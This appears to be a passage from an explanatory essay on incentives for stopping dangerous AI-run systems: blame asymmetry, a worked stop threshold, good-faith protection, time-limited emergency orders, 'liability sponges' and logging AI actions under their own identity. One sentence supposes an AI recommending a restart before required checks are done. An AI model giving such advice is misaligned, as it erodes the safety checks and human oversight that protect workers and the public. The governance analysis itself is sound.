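Stopping a system unnecessarily usually causes obvious losses for which one person is blamed. If someone wrongly keeps it running, the harm may fall on another company's workers or occur much later, and several people may share the blame. A manager may therefore wait too long to stop a system, even when everyone agrees about the danger.

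Suppose an unnecessary stop costs $1 million and a missed stop costs $99 million. Under the earlier hold rule, a manager should stop the system when the probability of danger exceeds 1 percent. If the manager expects blame for the whole cost of an unnecessary stop but only a tenth of the harm from continuing, the manager's own threshold rises to about 9 percent.

Companies can correct this by promising not to punish anyone who stops a system in good faith and within their authority, even if the stop proves unnecessary. They can still punish deliberate misuse. British railways have long fined passengers who pull the alarm without reasonable cause. One operator recorded 219 malicious activations in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

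Public authorities need a different check, because a broad order can harm companies that did nothing wrong. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A court blocked the suspension, criticising the assumption that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government withdrew the order and issued another with the same effect. Perez recommends that emergency orders against AI infrastructure state their reasons, expire after a short period unless renewed, set conditions for resuming, and allow affected parties a prompt review. When the danger is immediate, the order should stay in force during the review so that a well-funded company cannot delay the stop by challenging it.

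Wrongly keeping a system running should also have consequences. An operator who ignores a credible warning, or restarts before completing the required checks, should not escape liability because the AI recommended doing so. But the night supervisor should not bear all the blame if the company provided no working way to stop the system or left one person with too many alarms. Perez calls a person who absorbs the blame without having real control a "liability sponge", a term from earlier research on automation.

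Investigators can assign responsibility fairly only if they know who did what. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to log an AI system's actions under an identity separate from those of ordinary users and machines. If the system shares a supervisor's login, the record of a disastrous restart may show only the supervisor's name.
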